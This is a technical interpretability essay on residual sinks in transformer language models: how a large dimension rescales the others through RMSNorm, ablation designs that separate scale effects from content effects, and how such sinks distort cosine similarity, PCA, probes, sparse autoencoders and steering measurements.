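If the other dimensions keep the same pattern, the output shrinks as r grows only when the sink's gain is smaller than ḡ. If all the gains are equal, the sink makes the other dimensions smaller, but the size of the whole output doesn't depend on r.

The other dimensions are therefore worth measuring separately from the whole output. With gains like those in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 0.69 for the sink and 1.25 for the rest, a sink share of 0.95 would reduce the RMS of the whole output from 1.25 to 0.76 and the RMS of the other dimensions from 1.25 to 0.38.

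### When fixed gains could do the same

If a sink scales the other dimensions by 0.30 on every token, the model could get the same result without it by multiplying their gains by 0.30. Gains are the same for every token, so a sink has an effect that gains can't reproduce only if its scaling varies between tokens. This follows from the RMSNorm formula and does not establish which case holds in any particular model.

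If r is the same on every token, the sink grows and shrinks in proportion to the other dimensions, and the factor √(1 − r²) is constant. Deleting the sink and multiplying the other dimensions' gains by that constant would then give the next layer the same input, except in the sink dimension itself.

Now suppose that c is the same on every token instead. The other dimensions come out as

y(j) = g(j) · h(j) / √(E/d + c²/d)

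The sink now acts like a constant, c²/d, added inside the square root. Implementations of RMSNorm already add a tiny constant there, often about a millionth, to avoid dividing by zero. A sink of 100 among 1,000 dimensions adds 10. As a result, the output depends on how large the other dimensions were:

| Size of the other dimensions | Output without a sink | Output with r fixed at 0.95 | Output with c fixed at 100 |
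|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Without a sink, RMSNorm gives 1 every time because rescaling its whole input leaves the output unchanged, as Zhang and Sennrich show. With a constant sink, doubling the other dimensions from 1 to 2 raises their output from 0.30 to 0.53, so the output keeps some information about their size. RMSNorm roughly multiplies the other dimensions by a fixed number when they are much smaller than c/√d, which is 3.2 here, and normalizes them almost as usual when they are much larger.

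Some designers add a constant like this on purpose. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that appends a fixed positive number to each observation, then divides the resulting vector by its length. Without the appended number, (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). With 1 appended, they become (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.89, 0, 0.45), which a network can tell apart.

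Training may also produce such a device by itself. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced droplet-shaped blobs in generated images to strong spikes in the generator's feature maps, each of which was normalised separately. They proposed that a spike in one spot dominated a map's statistics and so set the scale of the signal everywhere else in that map. The droplets disappeared when they removed the normalisation. With normalisation, roughly one image in a thousand had no droplet, and those images were severely corrupted. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *basic facts about language model internals 1* quotes a similar guess about GPT-2, that a direction of very high magnitude might preserve some information about scale after LayerNorm.

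The sink's value can change from token to token independently of the other dimensions, so earlier layers could set each token's scale separately. Cheng and colleagues note that gains shared by all tokens cannot undo these differences. But the natural differences may be small. In Wan2.1, dimension 1188 is about 19% larger in the first frame than in a typical later one. With the sink shares estimated above, and if nothing else changed, this would shrink the other dimensions by only a further 8% to 10%.

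To find out which case applies, one can record c and E just before each RMSNorm for every token except the first. The spread of √(1 − r²) over tokens shows how much the rescaling varies. The spread of r itself understates this variation when r is close to 1, since a change in r from 0.990 to 0.995 lowers the factor from 0.14 to 0.10. If the factor hardly varies, the gains could produce the same rescaling.

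If it does vary, the next step is to plot log |c| against log √E, with one point per token. A slope near 1 indicates that the sink grows in proportion to the other dimensions, and a slope near 0 indicates that it doesn't depend on them. Wide scatter around either line means that c varies for some other reason. Nazari and colleagues describe the dominant dimension in their softmax models as roughly constant in size, which suggests a slope near 0. However, if E were also nearly constant, r would be too, and fixed gains would be enough, so one has to measure both c and E.

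### How far the comparison with softmax goes

An attention sink also works by adding a large term to a shared denominator. Let a be the share of a head's attention that goes to the sink token. Then

output = (1 − a) · (average over the other tokens) + a · (value vector of the sink)

Here the average uses the weights the other tokens would have without the sink. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models with ordinary softmax attention, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduces performance. The second term is then close to zero, so the sink's main remaining effect is the factor 1 − a. Qiu and colleagues compare this small value vector to the small gain on a residual sink.

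| | Attention sink | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sum in the denominator | a = e^(sink's score) / sum of e^(score) over tokens | r² = c² / sum of h(j)² over dimensions |
| Factor on everything else | 1 − a | √(1 − r²) |
| What mutes the sink itself | Small value vector | Small gain |
| Change that has no effect | Adding the same number to every score | Multiplying every dimension by the same number |

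The learned number that GPT-OSS adds to its softmax denominators also corresponds to a residual sink with a constant value. Both add a fixed amount to the sum used for normalization, so the output is small when everything else in the sum is small. The learned number has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output directly, like a residual sink with a gain of zero.

Neither attention sinks nor residual sinks are necessarily muted. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Similarly, a residual sink with a gain of 0.69 would pass a large value to the next layer, which would also receive smaller values from the other dimensions.

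A residual sink shrinks all the other dimensions of its own token by the same factor, and every head in the layer receives the result. An attention sink instead takes weight from other tokens, and the amount can differ between heads, so one head may contribute almost nothing while another is fully active.

Another difference is that softmax uses exponentials and RMSNorm uses squares. For a sink to go from half of the sum to 99% of it, its term has to grow from 1 to 99 times the rest. This requires adding 4.6 to the sink's score in softmax, but making the sink's value ten times as large in RMSNorm, which may be part of why residual sinks have to be so large. Squaring also removes the sign, so a sink of −100 rescales the other dimensions as much as one of 100.

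The case that a model needs a sink is stronger for attention sinks than for residual sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which attention should act only at a trigger token. It proves that a softmax model that does the task well must have a strong attention sink at all the other positions. In its experiments, a model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, did about as well with almost no weight on the first token. The proof does not carry over to RMSNorm, because a layer without a residual sink can still produce a small output through its own weights, even though its input has a fixed size before the gains. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether transformers need residual sinks.

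## Testing whether a large dimension sets scale or carries content

Ablation is a common way to find out what a part of a model does. It replaces that part's activation with zero or its average and measures how the predictions change. Setting a residual sink to zero has two effects. It removes the sink's own value from the next layer's input, and it shrinks the denominator of RMSNorm, which enlarges all the other dimensions. Running the ablation twice, once with the denominator free to change and once with it frozen at its original value, can separate these effects.

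### Why setting a sink to zero is ambiguous

In the example from the previous section, 999 dimensions have size 1 and the sink has size 100. If the sink's gain is 0.004 and the other gains are 1, the next layer receives 0.12 from the sink and 0.30 from each of the others. Setting the sink to zero removes the 0.12 and raises the others to 1.00. If the model then predicts badly, the likely reason is that the other 999 inputs have more than tripled, so the experiment shows very little about the sink's own contribution. If the sink's gain were 1, the layer would lose an input of 30.2, and that lost content could easily matter more than the rescaling.

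Much of the early evidence doesn't separate these two roles. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues report in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that disabling 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters cuts its performance by nearly 30% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Qiu and colleagues cite the damage from removing outliers as a sign that the outliers have an essential function. The damage shows that these models depend on the outliers, but it could come from lost content, a wrong scale, or both.

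### Ablating with the denominator free and frozen

Let h be a token's vector before some RMSNorm, and let h⁰ be the same vector with the sink set to zero. The two versions of the ablation are

Free: y(j) = g(j) · h⁰(j) / RMS(h⁰)

Frozen: y(j) = g(j) · h⁰(j) / RMS(h)

In the frozen version, the other dimensions reach the layer at their original values and only the sink is missing, so any change in the predictions is the sink's direct effect. The free version gives the total effect, and the difference between the two is the effect through scale.

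In a pre-norm transformer, the version with a frozen denominator needs no special code when the replacement value is zero. The sink's output is g(s) · h(s) / RMS(h), so setting its gain g(s) to zero removes that output without changing the denominator. This doesn't work in BERT, which normalises after each addition and uses the normalised vector in the next one, so zeroing the gain also changes the next denominator.

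One can also enlarge the other dimensions without removing the sink, by multiplying their outputs by 1/√(1 − r²). With the original run, this makes four combinations:

| | Other dimensions at their original scale | Other dimensions enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Sink kept | Original run (sink 0.12, others 0.30) | Scale alone (sink 0.12, others 1.00) |
| Sink removed | Denominator frozen (sink 0, others 0.30) | Denominator free (sink 0, others 1.00) |

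If enlarging the other dimensions does about as much damage as the free ablation, while the frozen ablation does almost none, the sink matters because it rescales the other dimensions. The two separate effects may not add up to the total because layers are nonlinear, and comparing all four runs shows any difference.

A residual sink also passes through many normalisations. A model with 40 attention layers and 40 feed-forward layers has 81 RMSNorms, counting the final one. The simplest approach is to test one RMSNorm at a time and edit only the copy of the stream that goes into it. Editing the stream itself would also change the denominator in every later RMSNorm, and later layers might write the missing value back.

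Ablating at all 81 together raises the question of what exactly to freeze. Once the early layers behave differently, the other dimensions drift as well, and pinning every denominator to its original value hides the effect of that drift. A narrower version keeps only the sink's part of each denominator fixed:

√[(c² + E′) / d]

Here c is the sink's original value and E′ is the current sum of squares of the other dimensions. It is probably best to leave the first token unedited in all of these runs, because zeroing its massive activations can by itself ruin the predictions.

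### Zero ablation, mean ablation and random controls

Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the sink at all, and mean ablation tests whether it depends on the sink's value varying from token to token. Suppose the sink in the example is 80 on half of the tokens and 120 on the rest. After RMSNorm, the other dimensions are then 0.37 and 0.25, respectively. Replacing both sink values with their mean of 100 makes the other dimensions 0.30 on every token, which is 18% below or above their original values. Replacing the sink values with zero makes them 1.00, which is 2.7 to 3.9 times the original.

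Mean ablation would leave a perfectly constant sink unchanged, even if the model collapsed without it, so a null result doesn't mean that the sink is useless. The average should use signed values and, as in the search for sinks, leave out the first token.

Neither ablation tests whether fixed gains could replace the sink. Mean ablation holds c constant, but the factor √(1 − r²) still changes with the size of the other dimensions. A test of fixed gains would set the sink to zero, recompute the denominator, and multiply the other dimensions by the average of that factor over tokens. If the model predicts as well as before, the rescaling didn't have to vary between tokens.

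Removing random dimensions is a useful control for the direct effect. If removing any dimension did as much damage, the sink's content would not be special. But random dimensions are a weak control for scale. In the example, an ordinary dimension holds about one part in 11,000 of the vector's squared length, so setting it to zero changes the denominator by less than 0.005%, and its effect through scale must be close to zero whatever the model does. No set of ordinary dimensions could match the sink either, because the sink holds 91% of the squared length. A better control for scale is to multiply the other dimensions by several factors, such as 1.5, 2 and 3, and measure how much change the model tolerates.

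### Confidence-regulation neurons

The closest precedent is *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studies neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Each neuron is one hidden unit of the layer and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The layer's output passes through only one more normalisation before the model makes its prediction.

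After that final normalisation, the output matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by the same number greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits changes these to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and raises the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from 0.44 to 0.83.

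A neuron can shrink the other components by adding length to the vector in a direction that the output matrix nearly ignores. The addition hardly changes any logit directly, but it increases the denominator in RMSNorm, which scales everything else down. Stolfo and colleagues looked for such neurons by selecting those with a long output vector and nearly the same direct effect on every logit. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training penalised large weights, so neurons that kept them despite having little direct effect were probably useful in some other way.

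Stolfo and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 Small's output matrix into 768 directions, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and ranked them by how strongly the matrix responds to each. The response drops to almost zero for roughly the last dozen, and the candidate neurons write almost exclusively into these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues then ran the ablation with the LayerNorm denominator free and frozen. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text and compared six candidate neurons with 100 random ones. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute change in loss over tokens:

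Total effect (TE) = average of |original loss − loss with the denominator free|

Direct effect (DE) = average of |original loss − loss with the denominator frozen|

Share of the effect through the normalisation = 1 − DE/TE

If the total effect is 0.10 and the direct effect is 0.02, the share that passes through the normalization denominator is 80%. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons but differed a lot for the candidates, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The procedure is the same for LLaMA2, which uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm.

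The share can be negative when a component's content and its effect on scale push the loss in opposite directions. Freezing the denominator then removes the effect on scale that was offsetting the content's effect, so the direct effect exceeds the total. The ratio is also unreliable when the total effect is close to zero, so it should be reported with both the direct and total effects.

Absolute changes in loss matter here because these neurons lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, so the changes partly cancel in a plain average. Stolfo and colleagues found that neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong. On text in which the same 100 tokens appear twice, the model becomes very confident during the second copy. Capping the neuron's activation there at its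 average from the first copy cut the entropy by up to 70%.

Unlike these neurons, whose contributions can spread over many dimensions and depend on how active the neurons are, a residual sink is a single coordinate that stays large on most tokens. A sink with a small gain would still work by the same mechanism. Stolfo and colleagues folded the gains into the output matrix before decomposing it, so a dimension with a final gain of 0.004 would have very small weights in the folded matrix and would probably appear among the directions that barely affect its output.

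Accuracy is a poor measure for this test at the final normalisation. Removing a fully muted sink there multiplies every logit by the same factor, which can change the model's confidence but not its top prediction, so accuracy stays the same. In earlier layers, rescaling changes how much a layer adds relative to what is already in the stream, which can change the top prediction. Measuring loss and entropy as well as accuracy is therefore safer.

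### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If confidence neurons work by changing LayerNorm's denominator, they should have no effect in a model without LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made this check possible by removing LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models. They replaced each token's own denominator with a fixed number, the average over tokens, so that no dimension could rescale the others. Replacing every LayerNorm at once irreparably broke the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model further between replacements. On a filtered set of text, the final models' loss was only about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm.

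Baroni and colleagues picked out three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, and these had the expected weights in every version of the model. Replacing all three neurons' activations with their averages lowered entropy by over 3% in the original model but changed loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

They also trained a version of GPT-2 Medium for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in. The three neurons still had an effect, but a smaller one, so the extra training caused some of the weakening. The effect disappeared completely only when LayerNorm was removed, which agrees well with the mechanism Stolfo and colleagues proposed. In GPT-2 XL, the same ablation reportedly moved confidence in the opposite direction, although the paper's description of the direction conflicts with its result for GPT-2 Medium.

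Confidence neurons do not fully explain LayerNorm's effect on confidence. The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy was 2.86 with LayerNorm and 2.53 without it. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three confidence neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

The small rise in loss shows that, after some retraining, GPT-2 models can predict nearly as well without any rescaling that varies from token to token. It does not show whether a model could have learned as well without such rescaling from the start. Baroni and colleagues also found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium reaches a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays at roughly 300 to 500 without it. This is evidence about special tokens and does not show what happens to a dimension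 that is large on most tokens. Part of the drop in length may come from a penalty they added during retraining to keep the tokens' vectors similar in size, though they saw the same change without the penalty.

The two papers use "direct effect" in opposite ways. Baroni and colleagues measure it by removing a component and letting the final LayerNorm adjust, which Stolfo and colleagues would call the total effect. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, freezing the LayerNorm denominator changed the estimates by 49% of the average effect. In the model without LayerNorm, estimates with and without freezing were identical.

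### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco et al., November 2025) is the main counterexample. It found that very large dimensions in the last layer often matter for their content. In each of the eight models, the team zeroed either the dimensions that were extreme on at least half of the 50,000 passages or all the other dimensions, then checked how often the model still predicted the next token.

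| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
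| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Keeping only random dimensions gave an accuracy below 0.1%, so the 4.7% that pythia-12b achieves with 36 of its 5,120 dimensions is far above chance.

With only its outliers left, pythia-12b predicts "the" on 15,272 passages and "a" on 5,015. These are reasonable guesses, since the two words are the right answer 7.5% of the time. Removing the outliers instead makes the model predict frequent words less often, which raises the number of different tokens it predicts from 7,504 to 11,116.

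Macocco and colleagues split each logit into the part that comes from the outlier dimensions and the part that comes from the rest. In pythia-12b, the outliers add about 5 to the logit of a frequent word such as "the", roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions together. Even when the model correctly predicts a rarer word, such as "States", the outliers still raise the logit of "the" more, but the other dimensions outweigh them. The outliers therefore act like a constant bias towards frequent words.

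This preference develops during training. After 2,000 steps, pythia-12b has seven outlier dimensions, and removing them does no harm. After 64,000 steps it has 21, and removing them lowers accuracy from 41.1% to 35.7%. The model already overpredicts frequent words at step 500, when it has only one outlier dimension, so it must initially do this by other means.

Three of the eight models don't fit the pattern. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, removing the outliers has little effect, and the outliers' contributions to the logits of the words they favour add up to about zero. When only the outliers remain, opt-13b predicts "I" on 46,181 of the 50,000 passages. In stable-12b, removing the outliers does a lot of damage, but the number of different predictions falls from 8,029 to 1,821, so its outliers seem to keep the model from predicting the same few tokens too often. Macocco and colleagues leave the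 explanation open.

### Why the results are compatible

The ablations by Macocco and colleagues test a different effect from those by Stolfo and colleagues. Macocco and colleagues seem to have recorded the last layer's values after the final normalisation, since they multiply those values directly by the output matrix.

In that case, their ablation takes place after the division and cannot change the denominator. It is equivalent to the frozen ablation at the final normalisation, so the fall from 43.0% to 34.3% is a direct effect. This fall is good evidence that these dimensions carry content, but the experiment could not have detected a role in setting scale. If it is unclear where saved activations come from, multiplying them by the output matrix can usually settle it. If the result matches the model's logits, the activations were taken after the final normalisation.

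Which dimensions count as outliers also depends on where one reads the activations. In pythia-12b, 52 dimensions have unusual gains in the final normalisation, and Macocco and colleagues describe these gains as elevated. Of these 52 dimensions, 16 are also among the model's 36 outlier dimensions, although chance would give fewer than one. The residual sinks that Qiu and colleagues describe have very small gains by contrast, so a search for large activations after the normalisation would miss them. The same search could pick out a dimension that is ordinary in the residual stream but has a very large gain.

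Biases can have a similar effect. The final normalisation in pythia-12b adds a learned constant to each dimension after dividing, so these constants don't affect the denominator. Of the 39 most unusual constants, 20 belong to outlier dimensions, so some of the large values may come partly from the bias.

Gains and biases don't account for all the outliers. In llama-8b and opt-13b, the large values seem to come only from the weights of the last feed-forward layer, which writes them into the residual stream before the final normalisation. A dimension with these large values could both rescale the others and contribute content, as could the dimensions with gains of 0.65 to 0.84 in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. Since the two roles are not exclusive, a test has to measure how much each contributes.

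Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outliers in opt-13b and gemma-9b may function more like massive activations. These are also the only models in which the last layer does not have many more outliers than earlier layers, so some of the outliers may persist through the network as residual sinks do. If the ablation was done after the final normalisation, its small effect rules out an important direct contribution from these dimensions at that point, but does not show whether they affect scale. Setting the same dimensions to zero before each normalisation, first with the denominator recomputed and then with it frozen at its original value, would test this.

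A single model can contain both kinds of component. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons that work partly through the normalization denominator, and token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the token frequency neurons and the outlier dimensions they study might belong to the same mechanism, but have not tested this.

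### What each result supports

The table assumes that the edits leave the first token alone and that "removing" a dimension means setting it to zero.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the dimension does damage with the denominator free, and nobody has run the frozen version | The model depends on the dimension, through scale, content or both |
| Large damage with the denominator free, little with it frozen (share near 1) | The dimension mainly sets scale |
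| Similar damage in both versions (share near 0) | The dimension mainly carries content |
| More damage with the denominator frozen (negative share) | Scale and content have opposing effects on the loss |
| Removing the dimension does damage, but replacing it with its average does not | The model needs a large value there but does not need it to vary |
| Removing the dimension and multiplying the others by the average factor does no damage | Fixed gains could do the same job |
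| At the final normalisation, entropy changes and the top predictions do not | The dimension sets the model's confidence through scale |
| Removing the dimension after the final normalisation does damage | The dimension carries content, and its effect on scale is unknown |
| Removing the dimension after the final normalisation does no damage | The dimension adds little to the output directly, and its effect on scale is unknown |
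| Removing random dimensions does as much damage with the denominator frozen | The dimension's content is no more important than that of others |

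## Keeping residual sinks from distorting interpretability measurements

Interpretability researchers compare residual-stream vectors, look for the directions in which they vary, and add new vectors to them. A residual sink can make up most of a vector's length yet contribute almost nothing to what the next layer reads, so these methods can measure little besides the sink. The distortion depends on the method and how much the sink varies between tokens. Most published measurements concern massive activations, and the usual corrections for those often leave a residual sink in place.

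### Cosine similarity

Suppose two tokens both have a sink of 100, and the rest of each vector has length 31.6 and is orthogonal to the rest of the other. Their dot product is 10,000, all of it from the sink, and each vector has a squared length of 11,000, so their cosine similarity is 0.91 even though they share only the sink. If the next layer's gain is 0.004 on the sink and 1 elsewhere, the sink shrinks to 0.4 and the cosine drops to 0.0002.

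When two vectors have the same sink value and the same length,

cosine = r² + (1 − r²) · (cosine of the other dimensions)

In the example, r² is 0.91, so even tokens with exactly opposite content would have a cosine of 0.82. A constant sink compresses the cosines into a narrow range but doesn't change their order. As Timkey and van Schijndel noted in 2021, a large, steady dimension raises the average similarity, while one that varies a lot also changes which tokens look alike.

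Even moderate variation in sink size can change how token pairs rank by cosine similarity. Two unrelated tokens with sinks of 120 have an overall cosine of 0.935. Two tokens with sinks of 80 and a content cosine of 0.5 have an overall cosine of 0.932, so the unrelated pair looks slightly more similar.

In two late layers of XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. But some of their measurements depended on special tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

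One study tested four corrections by comparing the models' word similarities with human ratings from four datasets. Standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large dimensions vary too much. Removing the top seven principal components usually helped, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Comparing the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

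### Variance and principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many such components account for 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in the middle layer of each model:

| Model | Dimensions | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
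| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

The largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layers is about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the Llama model. It takes 452 components to explain 90% of the variance in the Qwen model's last layer, so the information is unlikely to have disappeared in the middle layers.

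A maximum of 8,000 could belong to a massive activation or a residual sink, and the study does not separate them. Massive activations are the likelier cause, because principal component analysis normally subtracts each dimension's mean first, which removes a constant sink entirely. A value of 8,000 on one token in a hundred gives its dimension a variance of about 634,000. If the other 1,535 dimensions each have a variance of 1, that dimension accounts for 99.8% of the total. A sink that alternates between 80 and 120 has a variance of only 400, or 21% of the total. (Without subtracting the mean, even a constant sink of 100 would account for 87%.)

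The choice of tokens can therefore determine the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that leaving out the first position cut the top component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. Li and Subramani recorded only the words they were studying, which left out Llama's start marker and probably explains why that model looks so different in their table. But in Qwen2.5-7B the top component still held 99.7% of the variance without the first position, so dropping that position isn't always enough.

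### Two sets of controls from 2026

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, studied how far each layer cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. They measured this with the cosine between the two layers' outputs, which is negative when the second opposes the first. Their "controlled" cosine takes three steps:

1. Drop the first position.
2. Set to zero the five dimensions with the largest average absolute output across layers and tokens.
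3. Subtract each layer's mean output over tokens.

In Gemma-2B, the component of the next layer's output along the previous layer's output was −0.146 times the previous output's size with all three steps, but only −0.023 with the first step alone. Adding only the second step to the first gave −0.124, and adding only the third gave −0.181, so either one exposed most of the cancellation. Phi-3-mini showed cancellation only with all three steps. The correction mattered much less in other models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, the value moved from −0.177 to −0.189.

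Subtracting the mean is not always a substitute for zeroing the large dimensions. One test replaced a layer's output with random vectors that had the same pattern of variation. In OLMo-1B, the large dimensions dominated these vectors and reversed the result, and only zeroing those dimensions fixed it. The recipe picks dimensions by what layers add, so it might miss a sink that an early layer writes and later layers leave unchanged. It is safer to choose the dimensions from the residual stream itself.

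Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used different controls. They used the similarity between layers to estimate how many clearly distinct states the residual stream passes through, and compared each model with a reference in which each layer's addition is unrelated to what the other layers add. The estimate was below the reference for fifteen of sixteen models and 17% above it for Gemma-3-12b.

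They repeated the measurement using only the second token, then after scaling every token's vector to the same length, and then after removing the top one or three principal components. Under each control, Gemma-3-12b fell to between 27% and 42% below the reference, so it was no longer an exception. Llama-3.1-8B was 24% below the reference originally and 41% below when they used only the second token.

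These controls mainly target massive activations. Scaling a whole vector to a fixed length doesn't change its sink share, and the similarity measure already subtracts each dimension's mean, so a constant sink would not have affected it. None of the controls removes an individual dimension. The change in Gemma-3-12b is therefore good evidence that a few extreme tokens or directions had distorted the measurement, but not that a residual sink had.

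### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a token, such as whether a noun is plural, from the model's activations. Probes should be fairly robust to residual sinks because training can give an uninformative dimension a small weight, and a constant sink acts as an extra intercept.

Li and Subramani predicted English grammatical forms such as tense and number with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy throughout the layers, including layers where a single component holds over 90% of the variance. This result concerns large activations in general, and there seems to be no published comparison that isolates the effect of a residual sink on probes.

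Residual sinks are likely to distort probe results through regularisation, the penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from overfitting. If a sink scales the other dimensions to 0.30 of their size after RMSNorm, a probe trained on those dimensions needs weights 3.3 times as large to make the same predictions, and a squared penalty on the weights is 11 times as high. The measured accuracy would then depend partly on the penalty. Standardising the inputs, or choosing the penalty separately for each layer, avoids this.

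### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers often judge it by how much of the variance it explains. If one component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

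Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the top component unexplained. The unexplained share of total variance understated the error outside the top component by a factor of about 890.

The top component also made the results hard to reproduce. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The autoencoders limited the number of active features but not their strength, so many combinations of features could rebuild the same large component, and each run learned a different one.

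One remedy is to subtract the top component, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back before returning the activations to the language model. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the error outside the top component fell by about a third. For an existing autoencoder, omitting from the ranking any features that point partly along the top component raised the share to at least 77.5% without retraining.

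Common ways of preparing the training data do less about residual sinks. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, leaves out start, end and padding tokens and divides all activations by one fixed number. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI subtracts the average over dimensions from each token's vector and scales the result to length 1. Both methods limit the influence of massive activations, but neither changes a sink's size relative to the token's other dimensions, apart from a tiny shift when OpenAI subtracts the average.

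An autoencoder should still be able to reproduce a constant sink easily, using a learned constant in its output. A varying sink matters more because an error in reconstructing it also rescales the other dimensions. If the autoencoder reconstructs a sink of 100 as 90, and the other 999 dimensions have size 1, the next RMSNorm makes those dimensions 10% larger than they should be, even if the sink's own gain is close to zero. Passing the sink dimension around the autoencoder unchanged would prevent this. Delisle and Tan do this with the top component, but they did not test it on a residual sink.

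### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream, for example the difference between its average activations on cheerful and gloomy text. RMSNorm divides the added vector by the same denominator as everything else, so less of it reaches the next layer when the sink is larger. Suppose the added vector has length 10 and is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, which has length 31.6 excluding any sink. After RMSNorm with 1,000 dimensions and all gains at 1, the added vector has length 9.5 without a sink and 3.0 with a sink of 100.

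The token's own content shrinks by the same factor, so the added vector is still about a third as long as the content. However, a sink lengthens the added vector when its length is set relative to the token's total length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets it to a fraction of that total, between 0 and 1, because the size of the residual stream differs between layers and models. In the example, a fraction of 0.3 adds a vector of length 9.5 without the sink but 31.5 with it, which is as long as the token's content. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports steering strength relative to the typical size of the residual stream at the layer, which a sink would inflate in the same way. Measuring the length without the sink dimension would make steering strengths easier to compare.

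*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Cutting the strength by two thirds could therefore change behaviour a lot where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat.

The closest measured case comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors added at layers 23 and 24 worked worse than those at neighbouring layers. Adding the layer-24 vector after layer 25's input normalisation, instead of before it, largely restored performance. This identifies the normalisation as the obstacle, but the experiment did not vary a sink, so the cause could instead be small gains on the dimensions that the vector uses.

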